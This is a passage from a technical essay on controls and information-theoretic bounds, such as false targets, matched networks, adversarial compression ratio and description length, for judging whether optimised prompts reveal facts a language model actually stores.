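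Other interpretability tools also produce good-looking results on random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into many features, few of them active at once. In many settings, automatic explanations of the features fitted about as well for random networks as for trained ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm by matching the network's states to the algorithm's variables. It proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a perfect match always exists if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, and it reports non-linear matchings that reached over 80 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models. Both tools, like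 a prompt search, include a part that the experimenter fits to the network. Heap and colleagues also found that results depend on the kind of random network used. Networks with weights redrawn on the same scale as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained network's than the same model did before any training. An experimenter who tests a prompt search on only one kind of random network could therefore underestimate what the search can do.

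Random networks are still worth using despite these problems. They need no training and certainly don't contain the fact, whereas a network trained on text may have seen it in a wording that nobody noticed. They also reveal leakage from the facts used in the search, as the random BERT's score of about 20 per cent did. It makes sense to run this control first, because if the search succeeds on a random network, then success on the trained network is weak evidence that it knows the fact, and the experimenter can skip a better control. The better control is still needed if the search fails.

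### Trained layers with redrawn embeddings

Replacing only the embeddings with random ones keeps part of what makes a trained network easy to steer. If the network still gives the right answer, that answer can't depend on anything it learned about the words "Dante" and "Florence".

The network may still be relying on a general skill. One LAMA relation links a legal term or office to the place where it applies, as in "Governor of Tasmania" and "Tasmania". Soft prompts got 42.8 per cent of these facts right on a BERT with redrawn embeddings and 9.6 per cent on a fully random BERT. The trained layers had probably copied the answer from the subject, as they may have done for Sarajevo Canton. If so, the search elicited the trained layers' ability to copy rather than a fact about Tasmania.

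This control also understates how easily prompts can steer the full network, because the layers learned to process different embeddings. On pretrained BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts that almost always produce "piano" as a musician's instrument and "IBM" as a person's employer. With redrawn embeddings, it scored 0.0 per cent on both relations. A constant answer would have scored 22.8 per cent on instruments, so AutoPrompt failed to find even a prompt that always produces that answer.

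### False targets

One control is to repeat the search with a false answer as the target, such as "Verona" instead of "Florence" for Dante's birthplace. Both searches use the same network, so how easily the network can be steered can't explain a difference between them. If the search reaches "Verona" just as easily, reaching "Florence" is no evidence that the network knows where Dante was born. If it reaches "Florence" much more easily, either the network knows the fact or "Florence" is a more likely word for some other reason.

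The false target should have the same number of tokens as the true one and be about as plausible. The experimenter could measure plausibility with a sentence that doesn't identify the person, such as "The poet was born in ___", and choose cities that are as probable there as Florence. Using "Dante was born in ___" instead would hide the knowledge that the experiment is meant to detect, because a network that knows Dante's birthplace gives "Florence" a high probability there, and the false targets would be chosen to match it.

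A single false target may be unusual in some way, so it is better to use several. With 19 well-matched false targets, the true one would be the easiest of the 20 to reach only 5 per cent of the time if the network had learned nothing about Dante. In the sentence about Conti, where BERT gave Rome as high a probability as Florence, a search for Rome would probably succeed about as easily as a search for the right city.

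Youssef and colleagues list a dataset, CounterFact, that could supply such targets. Researchers made it to test whether they can change a model's facts, so each of its about 22,000 entries has an old answer and a new one. The survey also describes a method that keeps the answer and changes the relation, comparing the probability of "Hawaii" after a statement about where Obama was born with its probability after a statement about where he worked. A search could use the same idea, which would avoid the need for a second answer as plausible as the first.

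For a prompt that covers a whole relation, the experimenter can shuffle the answers among the subjects. Dante might get London and John Donne might get Florence. Each city occurs as often as before, so the class prior stays the same. But a complete shuffle also breaks the link between Italian names and Italian cities. A search would then do better with the true answers than with the shuffled ones even if the network had learned only that link.

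*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control for a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run of the model will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so that position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. The real probes still beat their controls by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. An experimenter could likewise shuffle birthplaces only among people whose names come from the same language.

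### Random strings

If a search can make a network output a freshly generated random string, as Chen and colleagues did with soft prompts, then getting it to output "Florence" with the same search is not good evidence that the network knows the fact.

A hard prompt that is far too weak to force a random string might still have ample capacity to force a city name. At 6.55 bits per character, a random string as long as "Florence" carries 52 bits, while "Florence" had a surprisal of only 2.6 bits in the sentence about Conti. Random strings are therefore useful for showing that a search can force an output, but false targets are better for showing that it can't.

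### Several searches on the same budget

Whether a search succeeds can depend on where it starts. The experimenter should therefore repeat it with several random seeds, which set the starting values, and give every network and target the same number of attempts and steps. A difference between two networks can be attributed to the networks only if it is large compared with the differences between searches on the same network.

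Recording only whether any attempt succeeded can be very misleading. Suppose a search makes a network output an answer it doesn't know in 5 per cent of attempts. The probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. An auditor who tries 50 times on a suspect network and once on the control will usually find what looks like hidden knowledge, even if neither network knows the answer. The proportion of successful attempts is a better measure, because it doesn't rise with the number of attempts.

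Running the same number of optimisation steps on both networks can still favour one of them, because a step size chosen on the trained network may work badly on a control. For each of their estimates, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with different settings and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. An experimenter could tune a prompt search in the same way, trying as many settings on the control as on the network under test.

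If a search stops at a 3,000-step limit without reaching its target, the number of steps it needs is unknown but greater than 3,000. Leaving such searches out would make difficult targets look easier than they are. The median can include them as long as more than half of the searches reach their target.

### A matched control network

The most direct control is a second network trained in the same way but without the text about Dante. It is as steerable in general as the original but hasn't learned the fact. If the search needs much less effort to get "Florence" from the original than from the control, the text about Dante accounts for the difference.

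The experimenter should run a new search on the control, not just copy the finished prompt across. A soft prompt is optimised for one set of weights, so it may fail on a second network that has learned the fact equally well. The experimenter can check for this by also copying across prompts for facts that both networks learned. If those prompts fail too, the failure of the "Florence" prompt is only weak evidence that the control lacks that fact.

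A matched network is hard to make for a real fact about a famous person. The experimenter would have to find every sentence that implies the fact, including those that call Dante "the Florentine poet", and train a second large model without them. Removing so much text would also weaken the control on other facts about Dante. Editing the fact out of the finished network may not produce a good control either, because Youssef and colleagues reported in 2023 that editing methods still altered unintended facts and that the changes did not hold across paraphrases. A network that has been through unlearning is no substitute, because the auditor usually wants to find out whether it still has the fact.

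Invented facts make the problem much easier. An experimenter can invent a poet and train one copy of a network on text in which she was born in Florence. A second copy should be trained on text of the same length and style about something else, since any extra training may affect how easily an input can steer the network. Chen and colleagues' experiment with invented authors compared a trained Llama-2 with the original, which had no such substitute training, so the two differed in more than the facts. In a stricter version, the second copy is trained on text in which the same poet was born in Verona, so each city is the true target for one network and a false target for the other. The main weakness is that a network may store a fact from brief extra training differently from one that appeared in many places in its original training data.

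Another option is to use facts from after the end of a network's training data. Youssef and colleagues list ECBD, a dataset of about 35,000 test items on things that were absent from models' training data, such as mRNA vaccines. Training data now includes a great deal about mRNA vaccines, so this kind of dataset goes out of date. A newer model that knows the facts will also differ from the older one in size, training text and method. Some later facts are easy to guess, such as the winner of an election with a clear favourite.

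The cleanest control is to train a small model twice. The experimenter could write 1,000 facts about invented people and assign each one at random to the training text of one of the two networks. Both networks would start from the same weights and train on the rest of the text in the same order. These two runs would let the experimenter compare, for each of the 1,000 facts, a network trained on it with a matched network that was not. The results might not carry over to much larger models, since Kuratov and colleagues found that larger models are generally easier to force into producing a chosen output.

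### The two-by-two design

Matched networks may still differ slightly in steerability, and a well-chosen false target may be more or less plausible than the true one. A two-by-two design combines the two controls so that these differences cancel. The experimenter searches for inputs that produce each target, true and false, on a network whose training data included the fact and on one whose data didn't. The table uses invented figures, each giving the average number of steps a search took to make the target the most probable output.

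| Network | Florence (true) | Verona (false) | Extra steps for Verona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact seen in training | 60 | 200 | 140 |
| Fact not seen in training | 150 | 170 | 20 |

If we looked only at the column for Florence, we would conclude that knowing the fact saves 90 steps. If we looked only at the first network, we would conclude that it saves 140. The interaction combines all four figures:

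(200 − 60) − (170 − 150) = 140 − 20 = 120 steps

On the second network, which was never trained on the fact, the optimiser takes 20 more steps to reach Verona than to reach Florence. Verona must therefore be a slightly harder target for reasons unrelated to the fact, and subtracting the 20 steps corrects for this.

General steerability cancels within each row. Suppose that the figure for a search is a + b, where a depends only on the network and b only on the target, and that knowing the fact lowers the figure by k. The difference between Verona and Florence is then b(Verona) − b(Florence) + k in the first row and b(Verona) − b(Florence) in the second. Neither difference contains a, and subtracting the second from the first leaves only k. If the first network had learned nothing about the poet, its figures might have been 180 and 200. The interaction would then be 0, even though all the searches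 succeeded.

The calculation assumes that a less steerable network needs the same number of extra steps for every target. It might instead need 1.5 times as many steps for every target. If such a network didn't know the fact, its figures would be 225 and 255, and the interaction would still be 30 − 20 = 10 steps. Comparing ratios avoids this problem, because 255/225 equals 170/150. Before looking at the main result, the experimenter should test targets that neither network has learned to find out whether to use differences or ratios.

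The design also assumes that, apart from any knowledge of the poet, each city is equally plausible under both networks. A random network can't fill the second row because it breaks this assumption. With an untrained network, the optimiser might need 400 steps for either city. With a trained network whose training data never mentioned the poet, it might need 20 fewer steps for Florence than for the other city, because Florence is more famous. The interaction would then be 20 − 0 = 20 steps, although neither network knows the fact. The problem would be much worse with "banana" as the false target, since any network trained on English text predicts a place after "was born in".

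Li and colleagues' figures for real and arbitrary tags form a two-by-two table of this kind, with a random network in the second row. For the optimised prefix, the interaction is (94.28 − 74.48) − (13.14 − 7.66), or 14.3 percentage points. This interaction doesn't measure how much GPT-2 knows about grammar. The random network's scores are close to those from giving the same tag every time, and always giving the most common tag is right 6 percentage points more often for real tags than for arbitrary ones. That is enough to explain the 5.5-point difference in the second row.

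One fact and one search per cell would rarely be enough. If the number of steps varies between searches with a standard deviation of 100, an interaction calculated from four single searches has a standard deviation of 200, so an interaction of 120 steps could easily be due to chance. With 25 independent searches in each cell, the standard deviation falls to 40, and 120 would be three standard deviations from zero. Spreading those searches over 25 different facts is better than repeating them on one, because repeated searches can't show whether Dante, Florence or Verona is a special case.

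## Can the size of the prompt measure what the network contributed?

Two tokens are too small to contain a sixteen-word quotation, so if a network reproduces one exactly after a two-token prompt, most of the information must have come from somewhere else. Similarly, a compressed file can be much smaller than the original document because the program that unpacks it supplies the rest. Measuring the prompt is therefore an alternative to controls such as false targets and matched networks, which compare one search with another.

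### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this idea into a test of whether a model has memorised a text. They define the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) as

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where y is the text, x* is the shortest hard prompt that makes the model M output exactly y, and the bars stand for length in tokens. A text of 24 tokens with a shortest prompt of 6 has a ratio of 4. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, compare the ratio to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Here the prompt is the program and the network is the computer that runs it.

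Nobody can try every prompt, so the team's search, MiniPrompt, looks for a short one by trial and error.

1. It starts with five random tokens.
2. It runs GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a gradient search for hard prompts similar to AutoPrompt. The first run has at most 200 steps.
3. If the model outputs the text, MiniPrompt starts again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows 20 per cent more steps.
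4. It stops when the next length is one it has already ruled out or is no shorter than a prompt that worked.

In their main experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues call a text memorised if its ratio is above 1. They also discuss stricter thresholds, such as the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text. Far fewer texts pass when that program is SMAZ, which is designed for short strings. Another possible threshold is the ratio achieved by a second language model that never trained on the text.

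Pythia-1.4B, a model with public training data, had an average ratio of 1.17 on 100 famous quotations, with 47 per cent of the quotations above 1. Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data had a lower average ratio, but some were still above 1. The search never found a prompt shorter than the text for random token sequences or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the training data was collected. Across four Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion weights, the larger models had a higher average ratio on the famous quotations and a higher share above 1.

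The team also had ChatGPT paraphrase the quotations, which lowered the average ratio to 0.68 and the share above 1 to 11 per cent. They take this as a sign that the ratio measures memorisation of exact wording. But some paraphrases still scored above 1, even though ChatGPT wrote them after Pythia's training data was collected. A network that has memorised the original quotation may need only a short prompt to produce a close variant, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the exact text was in the training data.

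The ratio can also be high for a text that a network has computed rather than memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which makes a chat model write a very long text. They leave such cases aside because they are mainly interested in creative works.

### What a failed search leaves open

MiniPrompt gives the shortest prompt it found, but a shorter one may exist. It rules out a length after a single failed run, although another random start might have worked. If it finds a 25-token prompt for a 20-token text, the true ratio of text length to prompt length is at least 0.8, but a 10-token prompt that it missed would make the ratio 2. A high measured ratio is therefore more reliable than a low one.

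This matters when comparing kinds of text, because the gradient might be easier to follow for some texts than for others. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random search that uses no gradients. It did slightly worse but gave the same overall pattern, so the pattern is less likely to be due to a peculiarity of GCG.

The result for random sequences is weaker support than it seems. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so for any length n, there are about 50,000 times as many sequences of n tokens as shorter prompts. Each prompt leads to only one output, so the chance that a random sequence has any prompt shorter than itself is at most about 1 in 50,000. Even a perfect search would almost certainly have found no shorter prompt for any of the 100 sequences, so we can learn little about the search from this result.

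Ordinary English is different, because a network can predict much of it. Suppose a 30-token news sentence has a surprisal of 5 bits per token, roughly the figure that Kuratov and colleagues' results suggest for old books, which makes 150 bits in total. Ten tokens from Pythia's vocabulary can carry 156 bits, so counting alone doesn't rule out a ten-token prompt, and therefore a ratio of 3, for a sentence the network has never seen. The ratios for the news sentences stayed below 1 either because no short enough prompt exists or because GCG couldn't find one. In the second case, a better search could make unseen text look memorised.

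A threshold in bits avoids this problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues prefer tokens because the ratio is meant for courts and regulators as well as researchers. They also object to measures based on a model's own probabilities, since a developer could rescale these without changing the most probable output. That objection doesn't apply if the comparison uses probabilities from a source other than the tested model.

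### A bound from counting prompts

Suppose we invent eight people and toss a coin for each to decide whether they were born in Florence or Verona. There are 256 equally likely lists of birthplaces, so the true list has a surprisal of 8 bits. Someone who has not seen the list builds a network, and an experimenter then looks for a prompt that makes it output the true list. If there are only four possible prompts, they can produce at most four lists, so the chance that one of them is the true list is at most 4 in 256, or 1 in 64. With 256 prompts, the network might be able to output every list, in which case finding a prompt that produces the true one would not show that the network knew the birthplaces.

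The same argument works when the answers are not equally likely and the network gives probabilities instead of a single list. The argument requires the network to be fixed before the facts are drawn.

1. Let q be a reference distribution, which gives a probability q(Y) to every possible list of answers Y. Assume that the true list is a draw from q.
2. With the prompt x, the network gives the list a probability pₓ(Y). If pₓ(Y) is 2^S times q(Y), the prompt saves S bits, because the list's surprisal is S bits lower than under q.
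3. For a single prompt, the average of the ratio pₓ(Y) / q(Y) over draws from q is Σ q(Y) · pₓ(Y) / q(Y) = Σ pₓ(Y). This is at most 1, because the probabilities of all the lists can't add up to more than 1.
4. Markov's inequality says that a quantity which is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches 2^S with a probability of at most 2^(−S). A prompt chosen in advance therefore saves S bits with at most that probability.
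5. A search chooses among 2^B prompts after seeing the facts. The chance that at least one of them saves S bits is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a step called the union bound:

P(some prompt saves at least S bits) ≤ 2^B × 2^(−S) = 2^(B − S)

A random network's weights don't depend on the facts, so the bound applies to it. If a prompt can hold 170 bits, the chance that at least one such prompt lets a random network save 190 bits or more is at most 2^(−20), about 1 in a million. The same limit applies to a trained network that learned nothing about the facts beyond what q contains. If a network saves many more bits than the prompt can hold, then either its weights contain information about the facts or q is wrong.

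The bound holds for every possible prompt, so a better search can't violate it. The only error a bad search can cause is to make a network that knows the facts fail the test.

Every choice made after seeing the answers counts towards B. Trying 1,024 random networks and reporting the best adds 10 bits. An instruction written without regard to the answers adds nothing. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat such an instruction, "Give me a famous quote", and found two extra tokens that made the model output a particular sixteen-word quotation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, two tokens can carry at most about 30 bits. If the quotation had a surprisal of 80 bits (an invented figure) under a model given the same instruction but never exposed to the quotation, the bound would be 2^(−50).

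The team then told the model not to give famous quotes. The old prompt stopped working, but a new search found another short one. The average ratios on five quotations were 4.74 and 6.54, both well above 1. The paper is inconsistent about which was measured with the instruction and which without. An instruction doesn't change the weights, so the model's refusal didn't show that it no longer stored the quotations.

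### Choosing the reference distribution

Finding a suitable q is hard. Suppose q treats all of LAMA's roughly 21,000 permitted answers as equally likely, and a ten-token prompt makes a random network give "Antarctica" a probability of 72 per cent after every subject. The other answers share the remaining 28 per cent equally. On the "continent" relation, where 72 per cent of the answers are "Antarctica", the average surprisal falls from 14.4 bits to 4.9. The prompt saves about 9,500 bits over 1,000 facts, far more than ten tokens can hold, although the network contains no knowledge of any place.

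The bound is correct, but it assumes that the facts are drawn from q, and drawing from 21,000 equally likely words would not produce "Antarctica" 720 times. If q included the class prior, it would also give "Antarctica" a probability of 72 per cent, and the prompt would save nothing on those facts.

The class prior is not enough either, because Naive Bayes and a network with ordinary language skills can both predict answers from the words in a subject's name. To test whether a network knows particular facts, q has to predict answers from names at least as well as a network that doesn't know those facts. A matched control network would be the obvious source for q.

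Small errors in q add up. If q overestimates the surprisal of each answer by 0.2 bits, the network appears to save 200 bits over 1,000 facts, which is more than a ten-token prompt can hold. Testing more facts increases the total error, while the size of the prompt stays the same. The saving per fact therefore has to be well above any plausible error in q.

Experimenters who can't decide between several versions of q can average the probabilities those versions give to the whole list. For example, they could use a class prior, Naive Bayes and two control networks. The average of the four probabilities is at least a quarter of the highest, so its surprisal is at most 2 bits above that of the best version, however long the list is. But averaging doesn't help if all four versions miss the same pattern.

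With invented facts, the experimenter can know q exactly. If software picks each birthplace at random from 200 cities, each has a surprisal of 7.6 bits, and no name gives it away. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, also used controlled datasets to count facts in bits, and estimated that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per weight. The survey by Satvaty and colleagues describes an older measure, exposure, which works with secret numbers hidden in the training text. If R is the set of numbers that could have been chosen, then

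exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where the rank is the secret's position when the model's probabilities put all the possible numbers in order. A nine-digit secret that comes first has an exposure of log₂ 10⁹, or 29.9 bits. In both cases q is known because someone drew the facts at random, which isn't possible for Dante's birthplace.

### How many facts it takes

As a hypothetical example, a hard prompt of ten tokens from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary holds about 170 bits. If it saves 3 bits on each of 1,000 facts, the total saving is 3,000 bits, or 2,830 more than the prompt holds. The chance that a network without information about the facts could do this is at most 2^(−2,830), if q is right.

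The bound holds even if the search optimised the prompt on these same 1,000 facts, because the prompt can hold at most 170 bits about them and the bound already allows for those. The table shows how many facts are needed for the total saving to exceed the prompt's size by 10 bits, if each fact saves 3 bits. That 10-bit margin makes the bound about 1 in 1,000. Each number in a soft token takes up 16 bits.

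| Prompt | Bits it can hold | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One hard token | 17 | 9 |
| Ten hard tokens | 170 | 60 |
| One soft token, smaller BERT | 12,288 | 4,100 |
| Five soft tokens, smaller BERT | 61,440 | 20,484 |
| One soft token, Llama-3.1-8B | 65,536 | 21,849 |

LAMA has at most 1,000 test facts per relation, so OptiPrompt with five soft tokens would have to save more than 61 bits per fact to pass this test. If the answer is guessed at random from the permitted answers, its surprisal is only 14.4 bits, which is the most OptiPrompt could save. It would therefore fail even if BERT knew every fact.

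A one-word answer can't pass if the prompt contains even one freely chosen token. If q gives all of Llama's tokens equal probability, a prompt can save at most 17 bits on "Florence", and one hard token holds 17 bits. A more realistic q gives "Florence" a higher probability, which leaves less to save. A prompt could save more only on an answer that q makes less likely than a token picked at random, and if such an answer turned out to be true, the first thing to check would be q.

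For a single short fact, a plain question is better evidence than any search, because the experimenter writes it without using the answer, so B is 0. Suppose q gives Florence a probability of 1 in 64, and the network gives it a probability close to 1 after "Dante was born in". The saving is about 6 bits, and the chance of this happening without any knowledge of Dante is at most about 1 in 64.

Even when a prompt passes the test on many facts, the result doesn't show which ones the network knows. A total of 3,000 bits could be 3 bits on each of 1,000 facts or 6 bits on 500 of them. In the second case, a prompt of 170 bits has room to force about 28 of the 500 answers, and Dante's birthplace could be one of the 28.

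Counting tokens can also be misleading because some tokens are rarer than others. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) finds that optimised prompts rely on tokens that are rarer in the training data than those in natural prompts. Counting every token as log₂|V| bits is enough to cover rare tokens too. An experimenter may assign fewer bits to common tokens, but must then assign more to rare ones, and must fix these values before the search.

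Soft prompts take fewer bits to specify if the experimenter restricts them in advance. For example, a search could adjust only 20 numbers of 8 bits each, and a fixed random matrix could then turn them into a full vector. Such a soft token can hold only 160 bits, slightly less than ten hard tokens, though the search may no longer find a prompt that works. A vector with few non-zero numbers also takes few bits. If only 10 of 4,096 numbers are non-zero, their values take 160 bits and their positions another 98.

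Feng, Xu and colleagues proposed soft token sparsity as a measure of memorisation in 2025. According to Satvaty and colleagues, it rests on the premise that models generate memorised text with higher confidence and determinism. High confidence after a search is weak evidence by itself, because soft prompts can also produce high confidence in random strings. The amount of freedom the prompt needed to produce that confidence would be more informative.

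### Counting soft tokens

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposed measuring how accessible a behaviour is by the number of soft tokens needed to bring it out. The conditional distance from a model M to a task is

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

where D is the set of examples, L is the average loss with the best prompt of n soft tokens, and T is the loss that counts as success. Many tasks have no natural T, so Nordby mostly uses conditional saturation, the number of soft tokens after which one more hardly lowers the loss. (The printed formula subtracts the two losses the wrong way round, so that any improvement would count as saturation.)

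He optimised prompts on many examples and measured the loss (lower is better) on new ones. The table shows results for Pythia-410M, except that the chess column is for Pythia-160M.

| Soft tokens | Repeat a one-token string | Repeat a nine-token string | Predict eight tokens ahead | Find a path on a grid | Predict chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 15.46 | 12.3 | 3.69 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 7.48 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
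| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 7.26 | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.557 | 7.16 | 0.544 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.0023 | 7.10 | 0.588 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.91 |

Nordby considers a behaviour natural to a model if one soft token is enough to produce it, and distant if it takes many. The repetition task gives reason to doubt this. The nine-token string was "the great and terrible meowster jones", which the model had no reason to produce until the prompt specified it. The prompt both forced the phrase and elicited the skill of repeating, so the measured distance combines the two. Kuratov and colleagues also needed only one vector to force hundreds of random words, although such text is hardly natural to a model.

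Early saturation can also mean that the model can't do the task. When Pythia-410M had to predict eight tokens ahead, one soft token produced most of the improvement, but the loss remained above 7. Guessing uniformly over Pythia's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8. Nordby suspects that the prompt may just push the model towards common tokens, which would be another case of learning the class prior.

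In chess, hundreds of soft tokens kept lowering the loss, but even the best model struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby concludes that these models may have no significant hidden chess ability, only mechanisms through which the prompt can improve things like the format of the moves.

The number of soft tokens also understates how much his search could adjust in this task. A separate small network with 128 hidden units computed each soft token from the players' ratings. For Pythia-160M, each of these networks had about 99,000 weights, so the 1,024-token prompt had roughly 100 million adjustable weights, compared with 160 million in the model.

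Nordby notes that the results depend on the search settings, that most searches ended before the loss had stopped falling, and that limited computing power was the main obstacle. These problems may be why 64 soft tokens did worse than 16 at finding paths. His method is better suited to comparing models on one task with one search than to deciding whether a behaviour was already in the model.

### Description length

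Writing out a soft prompt takes thousands of bits, but prequential coding avoids this because it never transmits the fitted parameters. It is one way to compute description length, the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels with a probe's help. Voita and Titov proposed in 2020 to judge probes by description length instead of accuracy.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same network, the same training procedure and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the first answer in a code based on the network's current probabilities, which takes as many bits as the answer's surprisal. Both then train on that answer and end up with identical networks. Alice sends the second answer using the updated probabilities, and so on. The total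 is

MDL = Σ −log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, after training on the first i − 1 answers)

where MDL stands for minimum description length, xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its answer. Bob can reproduce every update himself, so Alice never has to send the weights.

The same procedure works if Alice and Bob optimise a soft prompt and keep the weights frozen. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,000 birthplaces has a surprisal of 6 bits under q, or 6,000 bits in total. Under the prompted network, the surprisal is 14 bits for each of the first 50 answers, while the search is still finding a usable prompt, then 5 bits for each of the next 150 and 3 bits for each of the last 800. The total is 700 + 750 + 2,400 = 3,850 bits, which is 2,150 fewer than under q.

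The procedure gives a single probability to each possible list of answers, so it counts as one fixed predictor in the argument above, and B is 0. The bound is therefore 2^(−2,150), although five soft tokens would take 61,440 bits to write out. Alice and Bob have to agree on the search settings and the random seed beforehand. If they tried eight settings and kept the best, they would have to add 3 bits to B.

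The reference q should also be allowed to adapt to earlier answers. Otherwise the prompt gets credit for the pattern that most of the answers are "Antarctica", which a simple count would also reveal after a few dozen facts.

Description length can also be used to detect arbitrary labels. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 could not have predicted a word's made-up label before the prefix was optimised on that word. Each new word would therefore add several bits to the total, however accurate the optimised prefix eventually became.

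Donoway and colleagues argue that description length alone doesn't separate eliciting an ability from teaching it. Their measure, excess description length, subtracts what the answers would cost with the fully trained network:

EDL = MDL − n × (average surprisal on new test questions)

In the example, if the final prompt leaves 3 bits per new fact, the excess is 3,850 − 3,000 = 850 bits. This measures the information gained from the training facts during the search that also helps with new facts. Donoway and colleagues expect the excess to be small if the ability was already there and large if it had to be learned in training. The final score matters too, because the excess is also small when the ability never appears.

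For random labels, the excess is provably zero on average, because memorising them doesn't help with new ones. This makes the measure useful for general skills but less useful for a single forced answer. If a search forced one network to output a thousand unrelated facts, the excess might be near zero, because nothing learned in the search would carry over to other facts.

Small amounts of information can have large effects. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", which someone might answer with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A network may be capable of giving all three answers, and one example is enough to show which is wanted. Donoway and colleagues also warn that early training often teaches the format of the answers, and recommend scoring only the answer itself.

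The measure depends on the training procedure, so two procedures can give different values for the same network and data. Donoway and colleagues consider this desirable because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. Comparisons of what networks knew are therefore fair only if they use the same search.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, sometimes just a few bits in a single example. Controlled experiments in the paper link this difference causally to whether a model already had relevant knowledge. These experiments adjusted weights, so they don't show that the same gap would appear with optimised inputs.

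### Counting trained weights

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a simpler count, the number of weights that have to change. It compares a pretrained model with the same model after all its weights have been trained further on a task. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the difference in performance, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. The share recovered fitted a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as more weights were trained. This pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families.

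At 16 bits each, 10 weights hold 160 bits and 10,000 hold 160,000. On a test with four options per question, going from a guess to the right answer takes at most 2 bits of information. Ten weights could therefore hold the answers to 80 questions, and 10,000 could hold the answers to 80,000. A large gain from 10 weights on a long test would be strong evidence that the model already had most of what it needed, although part of the gain could come from learning the answer format. With 10,000 weights, it is much harder to rule out that the training supplied the information.

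Low-rank adaptation trains small added matrices instead of a model's full weights. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* finds that it substantially improves the reasoning of models with 32 billion weights while training only 0.03 per cent as many numbers. That is still about 10 million numbers, if the comparison is with all of a model's weights. In a separate experiment, 29 worked examples were enough to improve the reasoning of a 32-billion-weight model. The examples set a tighter limit on the new information, because training can't take more from them than they contain.

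The same training improved models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights only slightly or made them worse, so the examples alone were not enough. The largest model may have had more hidden ability or been better at learning from examples.

The number of weights needed also depends on the task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) adjusts a few numbers and uses fixed random maps to turn them into changes to many weights. A small image network needed more of these numbers to learn to sort pictures into 100 classes than into 10, although its total number of weights was almost the same. A task that needs few numbers may therefore just be easy to learn.

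The same paper applies the method to a very small BERT that predicts whether film reviews are positive. The experiment leaves the pretrained embeddings unchanged and adjusts only 413,314 of the 4.4 million weights through the random maps. The embeddings contribute to the result but aren't included in the count. The paper warns against generalising from this one model and task to large language models.

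## Does success on unseen facts show that the network knew them?

A prompt's size limits how much it can contain about the facts used to optimise it, but size hardly matters for held-out facts. If a prompt optimised on 800 other people's birthplaces makes a network answer "London" for John Donne, the answer came from the weights, the 800 facts made it easier to guess, or the network got it right by chance.

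A network that has learned nothing about the particular test subjects can still guess. On average, its accuracy can't exceed that of an ideal guesser:

expected accuracy ≤ average over test subjects of max P(o | s, D, G)

Here s is the subject's name, D is the set of facts used in the search, and G is any general patterns, such as the link between Italian names and Italian cities. The maximum is taken over the possible answers o. If software assigned each person a birthplace at random from 200 cities, neither D nor G would help, and the limit would be 0.5 per cent however large the prompt. A network without the facts would then get at least 10 of 100 held-out birthplaces right in about one in 9 billion tests.

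With real facts, the limit is higher and nobody knows its exact value. The table lists four regularities that raise it.

| Regularity | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Common answers | "Antarctica" is right for most subjects | Use every answer equally often |
| Revealing names | "Jean" suggests a French speaker | Remove such names or invent uninformative ones |
| Answers inside names | Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala | Delete these facts |
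| Duplicate or linked facts | France borders Spain, so Spain borders France | Keep linked facts together, or split by answer |

A baseline such as Naive Bayes, fitted to the same training facts, gives a rough estimate of how much these regularities help. It can only find patterns it can represent, so the regularities alone may allow a higher score than the baseline achieves.

The test facts must also not be used to choose the prompt or the search settings. Zhong and colleagues use separate development facts for this purpose.

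### Common answers

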